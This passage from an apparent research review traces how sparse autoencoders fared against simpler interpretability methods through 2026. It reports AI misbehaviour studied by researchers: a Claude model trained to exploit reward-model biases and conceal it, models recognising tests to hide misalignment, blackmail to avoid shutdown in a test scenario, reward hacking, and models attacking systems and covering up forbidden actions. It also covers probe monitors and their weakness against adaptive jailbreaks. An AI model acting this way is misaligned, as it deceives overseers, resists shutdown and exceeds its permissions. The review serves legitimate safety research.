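The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work aimed at understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It would keep SAEs as one of its tools and expected them to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring why a model had behaved strangely. It said that it did not consider SAEs useless and was not telling others to stop working on them.

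Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". In explaining their decision, they also cited other groups' poor results on probing, steering and unlearning, along with Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The clearest successes, such as the one with regular expressions, seemed to them like niche cases with simple concepts. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should not be so hard to find.

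The Google DeepMind team also doubted that SAEs or related methods would transform interpretability any time soon, and speculated that researchers had invested too much in them. There is less evidence for these broader claims, particularly about the related methods, which the team had not tested in this experiment.

Smith and colleagues recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs compete less over reconstruction and work more on fixing specific faults, and praised Matryoshka SAEs as an example. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with less compute. They planned to study differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They said they might return to SAE research if they found an especially promising direction or if others made significant progress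 on the core problems.

### The debate over what the test showed

LessWrong featured the post, and a moderator praised it for reporting negative results and for not overstating what followed from them. Other researchers disagreed about what the experiment had tested. Marks, whose gender-bias study introduced SHIFT, copied an exchange from the social network X into the comments.

In that exchange, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, distinguished three early hopes for SAEs: that they would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He still considered the first promising and said the team had tested the other two.

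Marks disagreed, saying that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalised better than linear ones. He thought the team had tested a separate idea, that a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few sensible concepts, and he had never found the case for that idea strong. Smith and colleagues conceded part of this in their post, writing that they were no longer sure whether an ideal SAE should do better.

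Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot. He would have been happy with a result slightly below the baseline, but thought the size of the gap meant that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment. His argument is convincing about practical value, because a developer who needs a detector does not care why one method is worse. It is less convincing about whether latents match the model's own concepts, since the team could not rule out that the model lacks a concept of harmful intent.

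#### Evidence against SAEs or against interpretability?

Marks also thought the team's conclusion was too narrow. He argued that when an obvious method that involves no interpretability beats SAEs, expectations for interpretability in general should fall. He counted a linear probe as such a method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it learned. If an ordinary classifier can already detect harmful requests, the task doesn't require insight into the model, so a better interpretability method would also be unnecessary.

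He treated other kinds of evidence differently. Poor reconstructions and unclear latents count against SAEs in particular. When researchers find flaws in a dataset by examining what a linear probe responds to, they are doing interpretability without an SAE, so the credit goes to linear probes instead of SAEs.

Marks would have accepted a version of the test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use, as in SHIFT. The team had done something similar when it cleaned the data, but the cleaning also helped the linear probe.

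Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, largely agreed with Marks. He said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and had done little mechanistic interpretability since the project's first experiments.

A reader also objected that the team had looked inside the model for a human definition of harmful intent, while the SAE might have found the model's own version of the concept, which could differ slightly. A linear probe trained on human labels has an advantage at reproducing those labels. The reader suggested using the probes to predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request. That would be a better test of whether SAEs reveal how a model works, but it would not help a developer who needs to block requests that people consider harmful.

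### A broader change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a much larger shift. The team had almost completely given up trying to reverse-engineer networks and now worked on specific safety problems, using whatever method suited each one. It would start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and try more complicated ones only when those failed.

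The team now wanted to measure progress on what it called proxy tasks, which are tests on current models, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden aim that researchers have trained into it, that stand in for a more distant safety goal. These tasks resemble downstream tasks more than they resemble proxy metrics such as reconstruction, which the team thought had misled it. It wrote that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had improved its SAEs' reconstruction scores without learning much about whether SAEs could make any given activation interpretable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the same month, Nanda said much the same about the first half of 2024.

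Overall, Nanda concluded that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations when researchers do not know what is happening in a model, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. The team's essay made the same distinction and mentioned one partial exception, a study in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, although they did worse on English-only data.

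The essay's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but largely because it had learned to recognise them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for the concept of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind said that when it was working on SAEs, it would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. A single example chosen to illustrate an argument cannot show whether SAEs help with steering in general, but this one agrees with AxBench's results for simpler concepts.

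This change went well beyond the March announcement, which concerned only SAEs and similar methods. Marks's argument leads to roughly the same position, and in the essay the team thanks him among several people who had made its points earlier and influenced them. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, summed up Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

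Some readers objected to the new approach. One commenter argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agreed that part of the field should work this way, but thought too many interpretability researchers already did.

### Gemma Scope 2

Later in December the team released a new and much larger collection of SAEs, which at first sight looks like a reversal. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the collection has more than a trillion trained parameters and that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The collection covers every layer of the five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions.

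The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activation it is given, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and predicts the block's output from a few active latents. A transcoder therefore approximates a step of the model's computation. Researchers can link the latents of several transcoders to trace how a model reached an answer.

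Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but hoped others would find them useful. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "less excited" about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour.

The new SAEs address several criticisms of the old ones. McDougall and colleagues finetuned the chat versions on replies that Gemma had written, as the harmful-intent experiment had suggested. They used Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. For some settings, they also released SAEs trained from different random seeds, so researchers can check which latents depend on the seed.

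They also penalised latents that are active too often, using a method that the team first described in its March post. An ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the total activity of all latents. Ten latents that are each active on 10% of tokens contribute 1 to L0, as do two latents that are each active on 50%. The new penalty also depends on the squares of these frequencies, which add up to 0.1 for the ten latents and 0.5 for the two, so training now favours the ten.

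With a strong version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This may not be an improvement. A commenter on the March post had pointed out that frequent latents might represent something real, and that a penalty might only split them into rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. A member of the team agreed that this was plausible and said the team would probably have checked the method further if it had been continuing its SAE work.

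Gemma Scope 2 is consistent with the March decision, which had kept SAEs as a tool. It fits less well with the team's opinion that the field was over-invested in SAEs, because free SAEs for a newer family of models make it much easier for others to continue SAE research. The technical paper relies mainly on the kinds of measures the team had criticised, such as reconstruction and automated interpretability, and lists comparisons with simple baselines as an open problem for other researchers.

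Other researchers soon used the release. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used it to study how finetuning changes a model, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used the released transcoders to argue that many transcoder latents are really neurons.

### Linear probes in Gemini

Smith and colleagues had suggested in a March post that developers could already use linear probes as monitors for unsafe behaviour that need little compute. By January 2026 Google had put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes. Four of its seven authors, János Kramár, Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, had also co-written the March post.

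A probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, did better still, though with wide margins of error.

The work also gives a reason for caution about the near-perfect score from March. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which are common in real use. The team tried attention probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues had introduced as a stronger baseline for SAEs, but these raised too many false alarms on long texts. They can also miss a short harmful passage in a long text, because the other tokens take up most of the attention weight. For example, if one token has an attention score of 3 and all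 the others have 0, that token gets 91% of the weight in a text of three tokens, but only 0.2% in a text of 10,000.

Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe called MultiMax, which replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t\,(y_t \cdot v_h)$$

Here $y_t$ is the activation on token $t$ after a small neural network has transformed it, and $v_1$ to $v_H$ are learned vectors. For each vector, the probe uses only the highest-scoring token, so the rest of the text cannot dilute a strong signal. This helped with long prompts, but jailbreaks and long conversations remained difficult. The new probes also did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts. The team compared the new probes with older probes and with language models, but not with SAE probes.

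### The team's work in 2026

The team's other recent work mostly follows the plans it announced in March 2025. Those plans included studying differences between models, and in a 2026 research update Josh Engels and co-workers reported that very simple AI agents can reliably find differences in how two models behave. Another update traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised finetuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Google DeepMind's safety researchers also list that study in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026). In another update, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and co-workers question the common assumption that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested.

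*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) examined a model that generates text by diffusion instead of writing one token after another. Several people who wrote the March post worked on it, but none of their credited contributions involved SAEs. The team has left open the possibility of returning to fundamental SAE research, but none of these projects involves it.

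## What have sparse autoencoders been useful for since?

SAEs usually lost to simpler methods at probing, steering and unlearning, which all start from a concept the researcher can already name. Many defenders of SAEs accept this but argue that they are good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. There is good evidence for that in text analysis and some in the auditing of language models, although a simple search did about as well as SAEs in the best-known audit. In late 2026, several researchers went back to studying individual neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace.

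### Concepts as outputs instead of inputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case for this view in *Position*. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input in "Does this text mention dogs?" and an output in "What do popular headlines have in common?" The output may be an ordinary concept, such as surprise, but the researcher doesn't know in advance that it is the answer.

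Their main example is generating hypotheses about a collection of texts, using a method that Movva and co-workers had published earlier. Suppose that a researcher has thousands of news headlines and knows how many readers clicked on each:

1. Turn each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text, and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Pick the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
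3. Have a language model describe each of these latents.
4. Treat each description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks", and test it.

One baseline was the same method without the SAE, which picked entries of the raw embedding instead. Others asked a language model for hypotheses, used topic models, or counted short phrases. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of them, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is a stronger set of baselines than most early SAE papers used.

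Peng and colleagues also explain why the faults described in earlier sections matter less here. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, the researcher can have the texts labelled for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that misses half of all protest headlines would be a bad detector, but it could still prompt a researcher to look at protests. The hypotheses do need testing on texts that played no part in choosing them, because if an SAE had 1,000 latents with no real connection to clicks, about 50 would pass a significance test at the 5% level.

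Other teams have used the same approach to compare models. One study found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another found that in the human preference data developers use to train chatbots, raters often favoured toxic responses and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability. Biologists have used SAEs on protein models to find patterns of amino acids that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures.

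The distinction fits the published results fairly well but not perfectly. Peng and colleagues mention good results on known concepts, including SAeUron's removal of concepts from image generators and the improved steering scores from better-chosen latents. They also accept that their argument gives no reason to do more SAE research to someone who thinks the important problems all involve known concepts. A safety team needs both kinds of method, since it has to find out what a model is doing wrong and then detect it reliably.

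### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic ran a direct test of discovery in March 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Further training taught Claude to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It then began exploiting others that it had seen only in the documents.

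Four teams that knew none of this tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. SAEs helped auditors connect the model's behaviour to its training, because they could see which latents were active when the model behaved oddly and then find training documents that activated the same latents.

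Semantic search, a simpler method, was a strong baseline. It ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, so an auditor can type in a worry about AI systems and read the top results. This also led to the documents about reward models. The game therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not that they were necessary. The teams also chose their own tools, and the team that failed lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its failure is weak evidence about SAEs in particular.

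SAEs may still have an advantage over semantic search in two situations. The first is when the auditor doesn't know what to search for, because a list of active latents can point to something they would never have typed as a query. The second is when the auditor lacks the training data, which semantic search requires and people outside the company rarely have.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

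OpenAI's best-known result with SAEs concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used an SAE to look for the cause in GPT-4o.

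They ran the model on the same prompts before and after the bad finetuning, listed the latents whose activity had risen most, and steered with these one at a time. Turning up one of them made the original model misaligned, and turning it down in the finetuned model suppressed much of the bad behaviour. In ordinary text, this latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it a "toxic persona" latent. They think the bad data strengthened a type of character the model had already learned in its original training.

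Nobody had to name that character in advance, so this is discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. The steering experiments both suggested the explanation and tested it. But emergent misalignment can also be controlled without an SAE. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-means, the simple steering method from AxBench, to find a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in smaller open models. Removing it greatly reduced misalignment, even in models finetuned on other bad data. The SAE added the link to villains' speech, which makes the behaviour easier to understand.

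### SAEs in Anthropic's system cards

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. These reports contain the best evidence that a leading developer uses SAEs in its ordinary work.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how Jack Lindsey's team used SAEs to study whether the model could tell that it was being tested. The team compared latents at different stages of training and found that some of those whose activations had grown most on alignment tests represented fake or suspicious content. Google DeepMind later used a steering experiment from this investigation as its main example. The latents did not improve steering in that experiment, but they had helped the team identify what to steer against.

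In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described SAE latents as one of several "practical tools for investigating model behavior" and said it was still experimenting with them. By April it was using them on a larger scale. *Section 4b*, from a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's later training and used latents for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), deception, distress and awareness of being tested.

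According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, Anthropic trained the SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It used gradients to find latents that affected the output, much as the gender-bias study had. The labels on these latents included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Templeton and colleagues recommended caution in interpreting latents about lying, and the same caution applies to the guilt latent. When it is active, the model is representing guilt, perhaps because it is processing a description of it, but this doesn't show that the model feels guilt.

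Monitoring of this kind also involves both of the tasks that Peng and colleagues distinguished, discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones. Finding a latent for strategic manipulation is discovery, but once researchers run it over thousands of transcripts, they are detecting a known concept. For that, the obvious alternative is a linear probe trained on a few labelled transcripts, which might well do better.

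Later cards kept the approach. The one for Claude Opus 4.7 again reported probing the model's internal activity for signs of concerning behaviour. According to the summary in *claude fable 5*, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "interpretability analyses" indicated that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive as it carried them out.

#### Too many latents to read

Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs "a valuable tool" for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, but says that studying transcripts with them "continues to be unwieldy". A short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, and many of the latents are about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's researchers had used pairs of contrasting prompts to narrow down the latents for the Opus 4.6 card.

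Three researchers in the company's fellows programme tried a different remedy. They averaged a model's activations over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the turn. If L0 is 50, an ordinary SAE produces 25,000 latent activations to interpret for a 500-token reply, while a turn-averaged SAE produces only 50.

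They trained both kinds of SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both on a set of turns. Given a list of latents, it picked the matching turn out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the turn-averaged one. But 77% of the time it preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn. Averaging therefore loses detail but gives a better summary. The post describes these results as preliminary, and it compares the two SAEs only with each other. A tougher test would be whether either helps an auditor find anything that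 a language model would miss by reading the conversation.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Outside the AI labs, the clearest documented use in a product is a system at the Japanese internet company Rakuten that checks text for personal information before Rakuten passes it on. The interpretability company Goodfire worked on the system with Rakuten and described it in 2025 as using SAE probes. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, notes on a podcast with two Goodfire staff, describes the system as working token by token while the model is in use.

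This is an exception to the usual pattern because it is a case of detection. But the same notes report that SAE latents sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. A company's use of SAE probes in a product shows that they can be accurate and cheap enough for the job, but it doesn't show that they are generally the best choice.

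### Circuit tracing with transcoders

SAE latents describe what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. Transcoders, which predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, were meant to show this. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of all later layers.

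Researchers use the latents to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active latent contributed to later latents and to the model's answer. In the simplest case, where one latent acts directly on another at the same token, the contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,(v_s \cdot e_t)$$

Here $z_s$ is the value of the earlier latent, $v_s$ is the direction it adds to the activation, and $e_t$ is the row of encoder weights for the later latent. If $z_s$ is 2 and $v_s \cdot e_t$ is 0.5, the earlier latent adds 1 to the input of the later one. The researchers then suppress or strengthen some latents in the real model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

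Peng and colleagues regard the results as some of the best evidence that latents are useful for discovery. In one case, Claude wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "starving rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active when the model finished the first line, so it seemed to have planned the rhyme before writing the second. In another, the model added 36 and 59 by combining latents for a sum ending in 5 with latents for adding roughly 40 and roughly 50. A researcher would have struggled to guess either mechanism beforehand.

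#### Neurons as a baseline

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits with gradients and reported that circuits made of the model's own neurons were as sparse as those from SAEs. Neurons are the natural baseline for circuit tracing, but for some time using them seemed hopeless because an SAE or transcoder circuit was thought to need far fewer parts. Arora and Wu had also led the work on AxBench.

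On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Another task, from Lindsey and colleagues, requires the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the separate steps, such as going from city to state, and steering them changed the model's answer.

This is the same kind of challenge that linear probes posed to SAE probes. Neurons need no extra training, and they have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model. The transcoder graphs still led to real discoveries about how Claude works, but Arora and colleagues' results suggest that researchers could have made some of them without a transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* similarly argues that many transcoder latents are really neurons.

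#### Latents that look alike

As with SAEs, the description of a transcoder latent can also be a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both responded to the colour green and directly promoted green-related words. When Claude had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent was connected to later latents for the number codes that represent colours on web pages. When Claude was asked for the code for green, suppressing that latent changed its answer to the code for blue.

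The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. The score was

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{r - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $r$ is the position it gave to the right latent and $n$ is the number of candidates. Putting the right latent first scores 0, putting it last scores 1, and random ordering averages 0.5.

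| Information about each latent | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later latents it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information about a latent, the ranking was hardly better than chance. The team had deliberately made these groups hard by choosing latents that looked alike, and ten groups are too few for precise figures. But auditors face the same problem when they have several plausible latents for one behaviour. The team found several latents related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one made the model use blackmail when turned up, and it was the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation instead of just discussing it.

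### The return to neurons

Researchers built SAEs because single neurons seemed unreadable, and superposition was the usual explanation. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong, but presented this as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata began with the neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which both share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it.

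He also retrained the classifier with a modernized design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones, which the toy models in the superposition paper had suggested would happen in a network short of room.

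#### What counts as one job

Language models required a different way of counting. In many recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two terms:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors, and SiLU is a function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The first term works as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the model's main activation, where $w$ is a fixed vector, so positive and negative values of $a$ push the activation in opposite directions. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and interprets each separately.

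In a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He did not yet understand another 2–4%. Many apparent mixtures seemed to be a single job that had grown in a traceable way. For example, one neuron responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. In 2023, his team at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, published by the Hindustan Times in 2026, reports that he rechecked a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because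 both the model and the standard changed.

Neel Nanda said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the overall picture, and he thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose. This objection is serious because a determined interpreter can find something in common between almost any two inputs. He also doubted that understanding neurons one by one could guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron may do something different in combination with others.

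#### Testing the neurons

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The study tested neurons by their effects and by how well descriptions predicted them, which partly answers Nanda's first objection. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its neurons.

Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of the model raised its loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, that would be a rise of 0.058, which makes the correct next token about 6% less probable. The neurons therefore have most of their effect when they are strongly active, which is also when they are easiest to describe.

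AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using the descriptions, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This was an easy test, as it was for SAEs, because the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They still found some polysemantic neurons.

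Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, came to a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect the model's output instead of what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases, which a description of its inputs had missed.

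A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

#### Are neurons any more useful?

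Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried neurons on some of the tests on which SAEs had done poorly. They chose the neurons from descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in finetuned models.

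As with SAEs, being readable does not make a neuron a better detector than a trained classifier. But neurons achieve similar detection results without the need to train an SAE. They are also competitive with SAEs at discovery, where SAEs have had their best results.

#### What is left of the case for SAEs

These findings weaken the original reason for building SAEs, especially in the parts of a model that have neurons to read. The neurons that Bricken and colleagues' rater could not interpret came from a tiny model, and Cammarata thinks larger models have narrower and more recognisable neurons. The 2023 rating could therefore be right about that tiny model but may not apply to a modern one.

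But many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running activation that every layer reads from and adds to. Its entries are not neurons, so it may not be readable even if the neurons are. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably does occur in the residual stream, where saving space matters much more. She expects it would cause too much interference in the neurons. If she is right, SAEs address a real problem, but researchers sometimes used them in the wrong place.

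Even in the residual stream, other methods may work better. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discusses a method that gives each concept a few dimensions instead of a single direction. A rabbit's ears and face, for example, can then have different places in the same small space. He expects researchers to use different tools for the residual stream, the neurons and the parts of the model that move information between tokens.

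### SAE use at the end of 2026

Anthropic, the company that did most to promote SAEs, has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic research on how models think and generalise.

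Lindsey's reasons are mostly about how the models now behave. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write reveals less. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted.

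Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, but neither company has abandoned SAEs. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after that announcement, and in June 2026 Anthropic was still using SAE latents to investigate transcripts. Anthropic's researchers use them mainly to find possible explanations for worrying transcripts, then test those explanations by steering the model or tracing its circuits.

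## Was it the wider field that exposed the weaknesses?

The history of SAEs could be told as a story in which a few small teams became too fond of their own method, until the wider field tested it and corrected them. That story rests on four claims:

1. Small teams promoted SAEs.
2. Those teams did not test SAEs against strong baselines.
3. Researchers outside those teams did.
4. The results changed what people worked on.

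People who had built or released SAEs took part in most of the critical tests, and attitudes shifted only after a leading SAE team reported its own failure. However, the small teams that started the enthusiasm ran few comparisons with strong baselines in the first year.

### How far the enthusiasm spread

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team still described its field as small but growing quickly. The founding SAE teams were small, with 5 to 26 authors per paper, but most had the resources of a large AI company.

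Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who co-wrote AxBench and advised its lead authors, says the wider field treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from about 23 May 2024, just after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, until 26 March 2025. He gives this account in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a comic rap song about SAEs and their rivals. He often met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach, which he compares to thinking that carpentry means hammers.

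Potts has an interest here, because his group develops competing methods, but he also objected at the time. On 5 August 2024 he wrote on Twitter that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me". He argued that SAEs had no record of practical successes that would justify neglecting other methods. If he is right about how far the enthusiasm spread, many researchers outside the original teams also bet on SAEs.

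### What the developers compared SAEs with

The developers mostly evaluated their SAEs against other SAEs or against neurons. When Anthropic tried two new designs from other teams, Gated and TopK, it compared their reconstruction at a given L0 with that of its older design. It also wanted to be sure that the latents had not become harder to interpret. In August 2024 three Anthropic researchers published further tests of how interpretable latents were. None of these evaluations could show whether an SAE was more useful than a linear probe.

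Some SAE developers did compare SAEs with other methods. In May 2024 Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared them with directions computed from labelled examples, while Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was working on SAEs. In October 2024 Anthropic compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations, although its baseline later turned out to be weak.

Better baselines were available. In a comment on Google DeepMind's March 2025 post, a researcher recalled that a 2023 project at the MATS training programme had found difference-in-means worked very well for both classification and steering. The results appeared only as one figure in a much larger paper. The project left out SAEs because they were so new, although Hoagy Cunningham was developing them at MATS that year.

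Two Anthropic researchers, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, had argued against relying on benchmarks. As Potts summarises their argument, interpretability researchers are still working out their goals and need room to explore without fixed metrics, or they will keep refining old ideas to raise a score.

Potts sympathises but thinks this freedom mostly helps famous groups. Without a benchmark, he argues, researchers at a company like Anthropic get attention whatever they do, while an unknown group has to justify every assumption. As an example of the risk, he cites Minimalism in linguistics, which Noam Chomsky introduced as a "program" in 1995 and which has still not become a theory. He also says his group built AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, and thinks Anthropic could afford to build a new version every week.

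Potts has the stronger argument for SAEs, because their developers were already optimizing for a fixed metric. They competed on reconstruction at a given L0, which carried the risk that Olah and Jermyn describe but didn't show whether SAEs were useful. Later problems with SAEBench's metrics show that the risk is real, but they are a reason to check benchmarks and use several.

### Stephen Casper's warnings

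Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, had criticised the field's standards before the first SAE papers on language models. In his 2023 series of posts, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", he argued that researchers relied on hand-picked examples and toy tasks and judged their explanations by intuition. He wanted benchmarks to measure whether a tool helped someone do a practical job. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he discussed the series and his own benchmark, which tested whether interpretability tools could find trojans hidden in neural networks.

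On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, with a probability for each. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out on 21 May, and he assessed it the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). He judged that it had achieved three of them but not the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods.

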